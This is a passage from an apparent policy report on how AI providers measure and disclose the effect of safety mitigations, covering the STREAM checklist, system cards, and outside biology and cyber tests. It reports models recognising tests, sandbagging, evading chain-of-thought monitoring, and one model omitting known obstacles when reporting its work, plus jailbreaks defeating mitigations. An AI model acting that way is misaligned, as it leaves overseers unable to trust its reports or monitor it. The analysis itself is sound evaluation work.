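Separating the layers still matters when different companies supply them. Mahato tested extra controls that a company might add to another company's model. Two of six combinations met the study's main criteria and seemed to distinguish well between benign and risky biology questions. In both, Claude Opus's own refusals accounted for the full 55.3-point difference between the two kinds of question. One added control contributed nothing, and the other reduced the difference by 4.3 points. Without this breakdown, a company that added the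 controls could have taken credit for Anthropic's mitigations.

A provider can estimate one layer's contribution by removing it and repeating the test. The contributions may not add up to the total. If two filters block the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. Other mitigations need their own test. Banning users, for example, would keep interrupting the testers, so Clymer and colleagues propose letting them continue, telling them when they would have lost their accounts, and adding the time needed to get a new one.

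### Effects that fade

The measured effect of a mitigation can become outdated when new attacks appear or when the provider changes the mitigation. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop an attack that defeated GPT-5.5's mitigations on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the mitigations, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking how well the final version worked. The six-hour result therefore applies to the mitigations as they were before the update.

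The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* includes reassessment in the documentation. Under this guidance, a provider states what its mitigations must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the mitigations, and documents evidence that they work. It then plans regular reassessments and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and sees value in publishing it, redacted if necessary. The guidance is voluntary and sets no interval between tests.

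Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep testing the model for as long as it is available, and that the provider have a month to respond when the estimated risk approaches its limit. In their simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the simulated attackers needed a long time to carry out their plans. A month would be far too long to respond to an attack that takes days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

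The pre-mitigation result stays accurate for longer than the post-mitigation result because a new jailbreak does not change what the underlying model can do, although better elicitation may still raise the score. In the invented example, a regulator needs both figures to estimate that, in the worst case, a new attack might raise the released version's success rate from 25% to around 60%.

### Models that recognise a test

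Models can often tell that they are being tested, and this may change how they behave. If the released version refuses more because it recognizes the test, the provider overestimates the mitigation effect. Suppose the released version in the example completes 2% of plainly worded tasks in the test but would complete 10% in ordinary use. The real effect is then 83%, not 97%. If the helpful-only version deliberately underperforms in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, the provider underestimates both the danger and the mitigation effect.

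The safety case by Clymer and colleagues explicitly assumes that models behave realistically in tests, and recent evidence on this assumption is mixed. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write out their reasoning. In 13% to 52% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the models remarked that they were being tested. The researchers identified 5,000 internal units, or neurons, linked to these remarks. Holding these neurons at their usual level of activity cut the rate to 1.4% or less.

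In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, but the written remarks explained only 4–10% of the drop. About half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The intervention therefore weakens refusal itself, so an evaluator who suppresses a model's recognition of tests cannot assume that the remaining refusals match those in ordinary use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning about deliberate underperformance, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search could not detect deliberate underperformance that left no trace in the transcript.

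A provider can at least report how often the model mentioned being tested, separately for each version and condition. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) records such rates for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. If the released version mentions a test in 40% of runs and the helpful-only version in 5%, readers know to treat the comparison with caution. A low rate is less informative, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

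## STREAM: a checklist for reporting dangerous-capability tests

Readers can interpret results from before and after mitigation only if the provider explains how it ran the tests. STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists 28 things to explain about a benchmark for chemical or biological abilities. Its three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist, then merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

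All the information must be in one document. If a benchmark's original paper gives the scores of human experts but the provider's report omits them, the report gets no credit for them.

### The six groups of criteria

The first three criteria, on threat relevance, cover how the test relates to a danger. The provider must describe the kind of attacker it has in mind (such as a novice working alone), the kind of biological or chemical agent, and the AI ability that would help. It must also explain what a score would show. A low score on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score may only justify further testing. For full credit, the provider must give the score that would count as strong evidence and state when it chose that score, since a company that chooses after seeing the results can pick a score that suits it. It must also include a sample question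 and answer so that readers can judge how hard the test is.

Nine criteria cover how a test is built and scored, including the number of questions, the answer format and who wrote the answer key. Six of them apply only to open-ended questions, three if people grade the answers and three if a model does. A provider that uses an automated grader must disclose whether it checked the grades against those of people or another model. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them higher.

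Under elicitation, the provider must identify the model version, the active mitigations and the methods it used to draw out the model's ability. To get full credit for the methods, it must give details such as sample prompts, the tools available and the limits on computing time.

The three performance criteria require summary scores, a measure of uncertainty and the results of any major variations on the test, such as a run with web search or with fewer mitigations. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to usually be the most informative scores. The maximum matters because a model whose answers are harmless on average may still occasionally produce a very dangerous one.

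A score of 60% is hard to interpret without a comparison, so five criteria cover baselines. If people took the same test, three of them require the provider to report who those people were, how they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Hurried or badly paid experts may do poorly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If nobody took the test, the other two require the provider to explain why and offer another comparison. If the provider compares each model only with earlier ones, every step can look small while the absolute level becomes dangerous.

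The last five criteria cover interpretation, and a provider can apply them once to all the tests together. The provider states its conclusion about the model's abilities or risk, the evidence for that conclusion and the results that would have led to a higher rating. It estimates how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to draw out its abilities, and within 12 to 24 months if the provider releases the weights. It also reports how long its safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about them.

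### How a criterion works

Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details for full credit. A report scores 1 if it contains the minimum and all or most of the further details, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. Criterion 3(ii), on mitigations, is typical:

| Level | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| Minimum | The relevant mitigations, such as refusal training, unlearning or filters, and whether testers tried to bypass them. If the provider instead tested a version without mitigations, it must label that version and show its results beside those of the mitigated one. |
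| Full credit | Which mitigations each tested version had; how rigorous the attempts to bypass them were, or why testers made none; and, where applicable, how far refusals affected the results. |

A good reason for not attempting any bypass is that the model refused none of the questions. As an example of a full answer, McCaslin and colleagues describe an imaginary team that spent 240 hours developing 47 jailbreaks, 39 ways around filters and 3 ways to retrieve unlearned knowledge.

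Further details do not make up for a missing minimum requirement. For example, a report that described those 240 hours at length but never named the mitigations would score 0.

STREAM sets no pass mark, but McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns full credit on every applicable criterion. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so not all of them apply to every test. For example, 20 apply to a multiple-choice test that human experts also took.

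### Grading an invented report

Suppose a provider publishes this:

> We gave the final version of our model all 200 multiple-choice questions in a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Refusal training and a content filter were active, and we did not try to bypass them. The model answered 42% of the questions correctly (95% confidence interval: 35–49%), compared with 60% for human experts. We conclude that the model adds little to biological risk.

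Many readers would find this clear and reassuring, but on five of the criteria it earns two points out of five:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2(i) Number of questions | 1 | The provider gives the number and used the whole test |
| 3(ii) Mitigations | 0.5 | It names the mitigations but does not explain why it made no attempt to bypass them |
| 4(ii) Uncertainty | 0.5 | It gives a confidence interval but not the number of runs |
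| 4(iii) Variations | 0 | It does not state whether it tested the model under other conditions |
| 5(i-a) Human participants | 0 | It does not give the experts' number, field or qualifications |

To earn full credit on all five, the provider does some more testing and rewrites the report:

> We gave our model all 200 questions five times in each condition. The final version, with refusal training and a content filter, scored 42% on average (95% confidence interval: 35–49%) and refused 70 questions. Two specialists then spent 40 hours looking for ways to bypass the mitigations. With their best method, the final version scored 61% (54–68%) and refused 6 questions. A helpful-only version, with no refusal training or filter, refused none and scored 66% (59–73%), the highest score we obtained in any condition. We did not check whether the questions had appeared in the training data. For comparison,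 we recruited 12 virologists with doctorates through a professional society in one country, and they averaged 60%. We conclude that the model's underlying ability is close to expert level and that a safe release depends on its mitigations.

Separating refusals from wrong answers leads to a very different conclusion about the same model. The original 42% score counted 70 refusals as wrong answers. The model got 84 of the other 130 questions right, or 65%, which is almost the same as the helpful-only score.

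### Full credit without a measured effect

Readers of the rewritten report can calculate the effect of the mitigations, which lower the score by 24 percentage points on plain questions but by only 5 against the specialists' best method. STREAM does not require this comparison, although McCaslin and colleagues write that providers should ideally test models both with and without mitigations.

The provider could have earned the same marks with much less work. Under 3(ii), it could have disclosed the 70 refusals and explained that it had no time to look for ways around them. Under 4(iii), it could have said that it also had no time to test other conditions. Readers would then know that 42% is a poor estimate of the model's ability, but they would not know the true figure. Reporting under STREAM can show readers that a measurement is missing, while Bowen and colleagues' proposal would require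 the provider to make it.

Even the disclosure of refusals is hard to enforce, because providers must disclose them only "where applicable". The first version of the invented report did not mention refusals, so a grader could not tell whether the model had refused nothing or the provider had left the number out. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions may not affect the score.

STREAM also grades only the reporting. A provider that runs a badly designed test and describes it fully can get full marks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. Grading only the reporting is reasonable, since experts can criticise a bad test only if the provider describes it. But graders cannot check the description, so they give a false statement as much credit as a true one.

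The other main gap is in the kinds of test STREAM covers. In a sample risk conclusion by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary provider calls a trial with human novices its "primary evidence" and adversarial testing "important evidence", but the first version of STREAM grades neither. McCaslin and colleagues left out human trials, often called uplift studies, because these raise problems that benchmarks do not. For instance, people in the group without AI may use a chatbot at home, and a company's own employees may be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for. An appendix gives preliminary advice on human trials, including that evaluators should report whether the model's mitigations were on during the trial.

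Later guidance covers some of the same topics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) deals with trials of this kind, and avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, datasets and protocols. Mitigations have received less attention. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explicitly excludes adversarial testing of mitigations, including automated tests of refusals.

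McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be relatively straightforward to extend to other fields, such as cybersecurity. Most of the criteria would apply with little change to the 100 cyberattack tasks in the earlier example.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Full credit sometimes requires details that could help an attacker, such as the specialists' best method in the invented report. The provider can withhold these details from the public without losing marks if its report states which of them it shared with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's attestation.

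Often the provider needs to remove only a few words. A sample question with the pathogen's name blacked out can still show how hard a test is. Published reports can also do harm by drawing attackers' attention to a promising approach, which biosecurity experts call an attention hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a brief from an industry body, outlines three tiers of reporting to balance openness against both kinds of hazard.

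How informative an attestation is depends on its wording. "We have received a description of the bypass method" would give readers almost no evidence, while "We used the method on 50 of the questions, and refusals fell as the provider reports" would give them real evidence. When a provider withholds elicitation methods, McCaslin and colleagues want the body to attest that the work was rigorous. For other details they require only that the attestation be relevant, so the weaker sentence might be enough.

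They also set no criterion for independence, which matters because few organisations have the necessary expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is an obvious candidate. It has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published some of its findings independently of the developers. But SecureBio also designed the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that several providers use, and two of its staff co-wrote STREAM. An organisation in this position could end up vouching for a provider's use of a test that the organisation itself designed.

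### Scores for three real reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so their scores do not show whether companies follow the standard.

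OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. If each criterion is judged by the best example in any of the reports, the three companies together at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met 8, so they could improve a lot by copying one another. None met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

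Some omissions changed how the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, but the experts had answered a harder version of one of the tests.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden an improvement. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but readers would also have needed an explanation of how that choice could affect the result.

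All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. As a precaution, two of them graded each test separately in most cases, all three then settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the scores were final. The sample is too small and too old to support claims about current reports.

### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

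Two other formats cover matters that STREAM mostly leaves out. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who carried it out and who paid. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, use software to collect published results and flag what is missing. (EvalCards, from Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, is a separate proposal for short evaluation summaries.)

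| | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical and biological benchmarks in one report | Any formal evaluation of a model | Published benchmark results for thousands of models |
| Who supplies the information | Provider or evaluator | Evaluator | Software, from existing records |
| Treatment of mitigations | Which were active, and attempts to bypass them | Whether evaluators had access with or without them | Part of the framework, but not of the reproducibility check |
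| Result | A score for each criterion | A completed card | Four kinds of warning or information, with no grade |

An Audit Card has six parts: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the provider chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. These are largely the facts a reader would need to judge an attestation. The card should also state what would make its findings outdated, such as further training of the model. That would be useful for results on mitigations, because a provider may change its mitigations soon after a test.

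Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. No report explained what would make its findings out of date. Only 2 of 21 governance frameworks (rules and company policies) required or recommended that evaluators report their access and resources. The scale is coarse, and Staufer and colleagues caution that a completed card may still be inaccurate. A small evaluator with a week to test a model may have to choose between more testing and paperwork.

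Evaluation Cards avoid most of that paperwork. The software matches different names for the same model or benchmark, then shows readers whether they could repeat a test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the result and whether it can be compared with others. Researchers can see which settings are missing, and other readers get the same information in plain sentences.

The first collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases. The figures describe only the public records that the software collected. Other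 records may contain some of the missing settings, so the figures don't measure what providers know about their own tests.

The repeatability check covers only a few settings, such as maximum answer length and the randomness of the model's output. A result can therefore pass even if nobody recorded whether the model's mitigations were on.

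## What companies publish: two system cards and the surveys

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a flagship model with a system card. Both companies signed the EU Code, but neither the Code nor California's law clearly requires them to publish how much their mitigations reduce a risk. A company therefore chooses whether to include such a figure in its card.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers two models, Astra and Sol.

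### What the summaries report

Each company rates dangerous abilities on its own scale. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a CB-2 model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical, and Critical is the higher.

The table compares the companies' own summaries on biology, hacking and one everyday harm. The newsletter commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main OpenAI passages.

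| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: ability | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2; only modestly different from Claude Mythos 5.1 | High |
| Biology: mitigations | The same as on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | OpenAI's strongest so far |
| Cyber: ability | At least equal to Mythos 5.1 on every test in the card | Critical |
| Cyber: mitigations | The same policy as on Claude Opus 5; about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 | OpenAI's strongest so far; refusals adjusted after resistance to jailbreaks fell |
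| An everyday harm | Slightly fewer harmless answers than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work |

Almost every entry is a rating or a comparison with an earlier model, so readers learn the direction of a change but not its size. Anthropic describes one difference, Opus 5.5's slightly worse result than Opus 5 on election integrity, as within the margin of error. Its summary has no such note about the decline on illegal substances, so readers can't tell from it whether that decline is real.

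Comparisons with the previous model can also hide a slow decline. Anthropic called Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on harmful requests and Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to Opus 5. If a model gave harmless answers 99% of the time and each of the next six models did half a percentage point worse than the one before, the developer could honestly call each one "comparable" to its predecessor, even though the rate of harmful answers would have risen from 1% to 4%.

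The biology rating "Treated as CB-1" is partly a precaution, not purely a test result. Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. It therefore assumed that Opus 5 did and applied the matching mitigations, including real-time filters and protection against theft of the weights.

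Anthropic added that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the necessary mitigations are in place, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. This saves effort on a question that would not change the release decision. But the public may then get the least information about a model's underlying ability in cases where the company relies most heavily on mitigations.

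OpenAI's biology chapter is long for its rating. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, it fills pages 7 to 22 of the PDF and includes several tests that were new to him. In one, called Bio-Probe, which OpenAI labels exploratory, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. Keeping the results private is sensible because the model cannot have seen them in training, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the test. The test is also small. If a model's estimates fell on the correct side of 50% for 15 of the 21 results, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 50% to 86%, so it might do no better than chance.

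Another new test, by Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra could carry out on its own, using three harmless organisms as stand-ins. Both tests measure the model's capabilities, not what OpenAI's mitigations prevent.

### Different versions, different defaults

The two companies usually run their tests with different mitigations active. The Opus 5 card reports results for the final model with its mitigations unless Anthropic specifies otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), also from July, reports harmful-content tests of the model without system-level mitigations, such as the filters that run beside it.

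OpenAI's test version is neither pre-mitigation nor post-mitigation as Bowen and colleagues define the terms. It has had refusal training, so it is not a helpful-only model, but it lacks the filters that users encounter. Testing this version makes sense because OpenAI wants the model itself to behave well even if a filter fails. But there are no scores for the helpful-only model or the model with filters to compare the result with.

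The results on self-harm are an example. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations, built around cases in which earlier models did not give ideal answers, and reports how often a model avoids an answer that breaks its policy:

| Model | Answers that did not break the self-harm policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% |

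A reader can infer that, with the filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 5.5% of these hard conversations. OpenAI points out that the figure does not apply to ordinary use. It also does not show what refusal training achieved, because there is no score for a version without that training, or what the filters add, because there is no score for the finished product.

Even the improvement of 2.8 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret, because OpenAI's results table omits the number of conversations and the margin of error. With 300 conversations per model, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points, so the gain could be chance. With 1,000, it would be about two points, and the gain would probably be real.

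OpenAI's second method is more informative about everyday use. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and used an automated grader to look for violations. From the results, it predicted that disallowed answers about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of answers, while disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

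Here OpenAI was much more open about uncertainty. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on the model's own past conversations and comparing the predictions with what GPT-5.5 had done. The two typically differed by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI also named its statistical test and disclosed that it had not corrected for multiple comparisons, which raises the chance that one of the two changes is a fluke. The forecast still covers only what the model writes before any filter acts. If OpenAI also ran the same conversations through the full product, it could publish the effect of its filters on everyday harms with little extra work.

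### Influence operations in the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic comes closest to a before-and-after comparison in its test of covert influence operations, such as propaganda campaigns that use fake accounts. The test measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated operation. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run such an operation by itself, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. The summary described both results in words rather than numbers.

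Anthropic reports that a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. It describes this version as having "reduced safety training", which suggests that some safety training remained. If the version still refused some of the tasks, its score understates what the model can do, as happened with Meta's models "without guardrails".

Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations in tests with several turns of conversation. The two findings are more worrying together than alone, because the model's underlying ability increased while it handled harmful conversations on the same subject less well.

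How worrying this is depends on figures that the summary does not give. The *Safety Gap Toolkit* multiplies ability by compliance. If Opus 5 could complete 20% of an operation and complied with 5% of harmful requests, the result would be 1%. If the figures for Opus 5.5 were 30% and 10%, the result would be 3%. Those two modest changes would triple the result, but with smaller changes the increase could be negligible.

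A reader also cannot calculate the effect of the mitigations by subtracting one result from the other, because the ability test and the conversation test use different tasks. Anthropic ran its tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, including this one, without the additional mitigations it applies in the product. Those mitigations might catch anywhere from very little to most of what the model itself lets through.

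In the same set of tests, Opus 5.5, acting as an agent, helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and it refused malicious requests less often than any of them. Customers in cybersecurity may welcome the first result, but both probably have the same cause, which is that the model refuses less overall. The gap between its rates for the two kinds of request would show whether Opus 5.5 is also worse at telling them apart. Mahato reported this gap for biology questions.

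### The British cyber test beside OpenAI's card

OpenAI's summary rates the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as Critical. The AI Security Institute's testing on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, provides outside evidence for Astra's rating.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute built the network over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. From 10 to 13 November, the Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber mitigations off.

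| Model | Runs that broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are a better guide to what an attacker should expect. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could still be below 100%, and the 95% interval starts at about 74%. Even 74% would be very high for a network with no planted weakness. The Institute agreed that both Astra models meet OpenAI's threshold for Critical.

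A real attack would be harder than the simulation, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended. These limits affect conclusions about real companies more than comparisons between models.

In its older card, from July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find pieces of an attack but could not carry out a complete one by itself against a hardened target. The Institute's test result for the model, published five months later, agrees with that. OpenAI's ratings for both generations therefore have outside support, at least on this one network.

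OpenAI's account of its mitigations is harder to check. In the formula from the section on Bowen and colleagues' proposal, the mitigation effect is E(a) = 1 − P(a)/P₀. The AI Security Institute measured P₀, the success rate without mitigations, as 100%, which reduces the formula to E(a) = 1 − P(a). The only missing figure is P(a), how often an attacker who puts in effort a would succeed with the public version. The Institute's results are compatible with an effect of 100%, if the mitigations always hold, and with an effect close to zero, if an attacker finds a reliable jailbreak.

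Measuring P(a) would take another set of runs in which skilled testers attack the public version. Twelve runs would give only a rough estimate. If 3 succeeded, the mitigation effect would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 95%. The computing for more runs would not be expensive, at a median of $168 each, but paying the testers probably would be.

OpenAI discloses that resistance to jailbreaks got worse during the development of GPT-6.2, and that it responded by adjusting what both models refuse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly solved. To judge whether the adjustment worked, a reader needs results from the same attack on the previous model, the new model before the adjustment and the new model on release. The reader also needs the rate at which harmless requests are refused.

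Other OpenAI statements about cyber mitigations do not show the mitigations' effects, though they appear to. In July it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's mitigations block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. If the older filters blocked 1 request in 1,000, the new ones would block 10. The extra 9 might be attacks that the old filters missed or ordinary security work. OpenAI acknowledged the second possibility by letting users easily retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

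Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also wrote that it believed, based on retrospective testing, that its production mitigations would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in happened while filters were off for an evaluation. This could be the most valuable claim any company has made about the effect of mitigations in a real incident. To check it, outsiders would need to know how many times OpenAI replayed the attack, at which step the mitigations stopped it and whether the model then tried another route.

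### Monitoring that is getting weaker

OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model works with tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

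Companies have little reason to invent findings like these, which makes the findings more credible than a reassuring result would be. They also show why listing mitigations is a poor substitute for measuring their effects. On a list, monitoring would look stronger in GPT-6 Astra's card than before because OpenAI applied it more widely, even though the share of misbehaviour it catches may have fallen.

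GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, so its refusal rates in tests are a less reliable guide to how often it refuses in ordinary use.

### A biology test with each layer removed

The clearest public measurement of a mitigation on either model comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, rather than from the companies. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one model with different layers of mitigation. All the versions started from the same trained model, so differences in refusals can be attributed to the mitigations.

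One of its tests asks the model to help evade screening, the checks that companies run before they manufacture DNA to order. The share of requests refused varied enormously:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's own mitigations | Biology filters | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Railfree" | Off | Off | 0% |
| Early version | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | On, after a fix | Off | 100% |
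| Three production versions | On | On | 100% |

SecureBio received the first versions on 26 October and reported the 2.1% to OpenAI four days later. Earlier models had refused every request in this test even with the filters off, so something had gone wrong in the new model's training or settings. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the model then refused every request with the filters off. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

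Testing only the finished product would not have revealed the problem, because with the filters on, the refusal rate was 100% both before and after the fix. Before the fix, there was almost no other safeguard if an attacker got past the filters, or for approved users for whom OpenAI switches them off.

That attacker would have gained a lot, since the railfree version scored 69.8% on the same test, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. The production mitigations reduced this ability to zero for the requests in the test. The test does not show how well they work against someone who spends a week disguising the requests.

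The early version's 2.1% refusal rate does not mean that it gave dangerous help in the other 97.9% of cases. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then explained how to evade the screening. A refusal rate counts these answers the same as full cooperation, although SecureBio regards them as a smaller direct risk. SecureBio also notes that the method could work with a harmful sequence.

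SecureBio's knowledge scores do not measure the effect of mitigations. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for human experts, but this score excludes questions that the model refused. All four versions that SecureBio tested scored between roughly 59% and 62%, as one would expect when refusals do not affect the score.

OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and published its own summary and technical report. Other outside testers have had less independence. METR (2026) examined how far Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks over ten business days. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic writes in the card that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about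 AI research. However, METR did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

### Cards that go out of date

A provider can change a model's mitigations after it publishes the card. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. The aim was to stop blocking harmless questions, and Fable 5 still refuses dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Out of every 1,000 requests it used to block, it now answers about 850. The change is a pure gain for users if all 850 are harmless, but it weakens the mitigation if 10 of them are dangerous. The 85% figure is the same either way, so a reader needs results from a test on dangerous requests from before and after the change.

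SecureBio now runs such a test regularly. Its BioTIER benchmark has 542 questions written by specialists, some on topics that SecureBio thinks every model should refuse and some on ordinary biology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most results were stable, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign questions to about 57% within days.

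A change of 20 points in a month would make that part of a launch-day card wrong. The change may well have been an improvement for users, and the chart does not show its cause. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a change log, which is the natural place to record such changes. A log is only useful for this if the company repeats its tests after changing a mitigation and adds the new results.

### Length and coverage

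The contents list of the Opus 5 card runs to page 193 and that of the GPT-5.6 card to page 79, but much of that length has little to do with mitigations. The Opus 5 card has 43 pages on general abilities such as coding and mathematics, and 29 on the model's own welfare. Its sections on how much cyber misuse the mitigations cover and how well those mitigations resist attack total six pages. The GPT-5.6 card has 33 pages on dangerous abilities and 11 on the mitigations against them.

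Page counts suggest which results companies find easiest to produce, though they are a crude measure because one table can be as informative as ten pages of description. Companies can run a benchmark on each new model with little extra work, while testing mitigations requires people or programs to attack them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but that figure doesn't measure what the search found.

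Google has published much less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complains that Google often mentioned a test and what it had learned without giving the results. He found several cases of the same omission in Anthropic's card, so a long card can also leave out the results readers most want.

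### What the surveys measure

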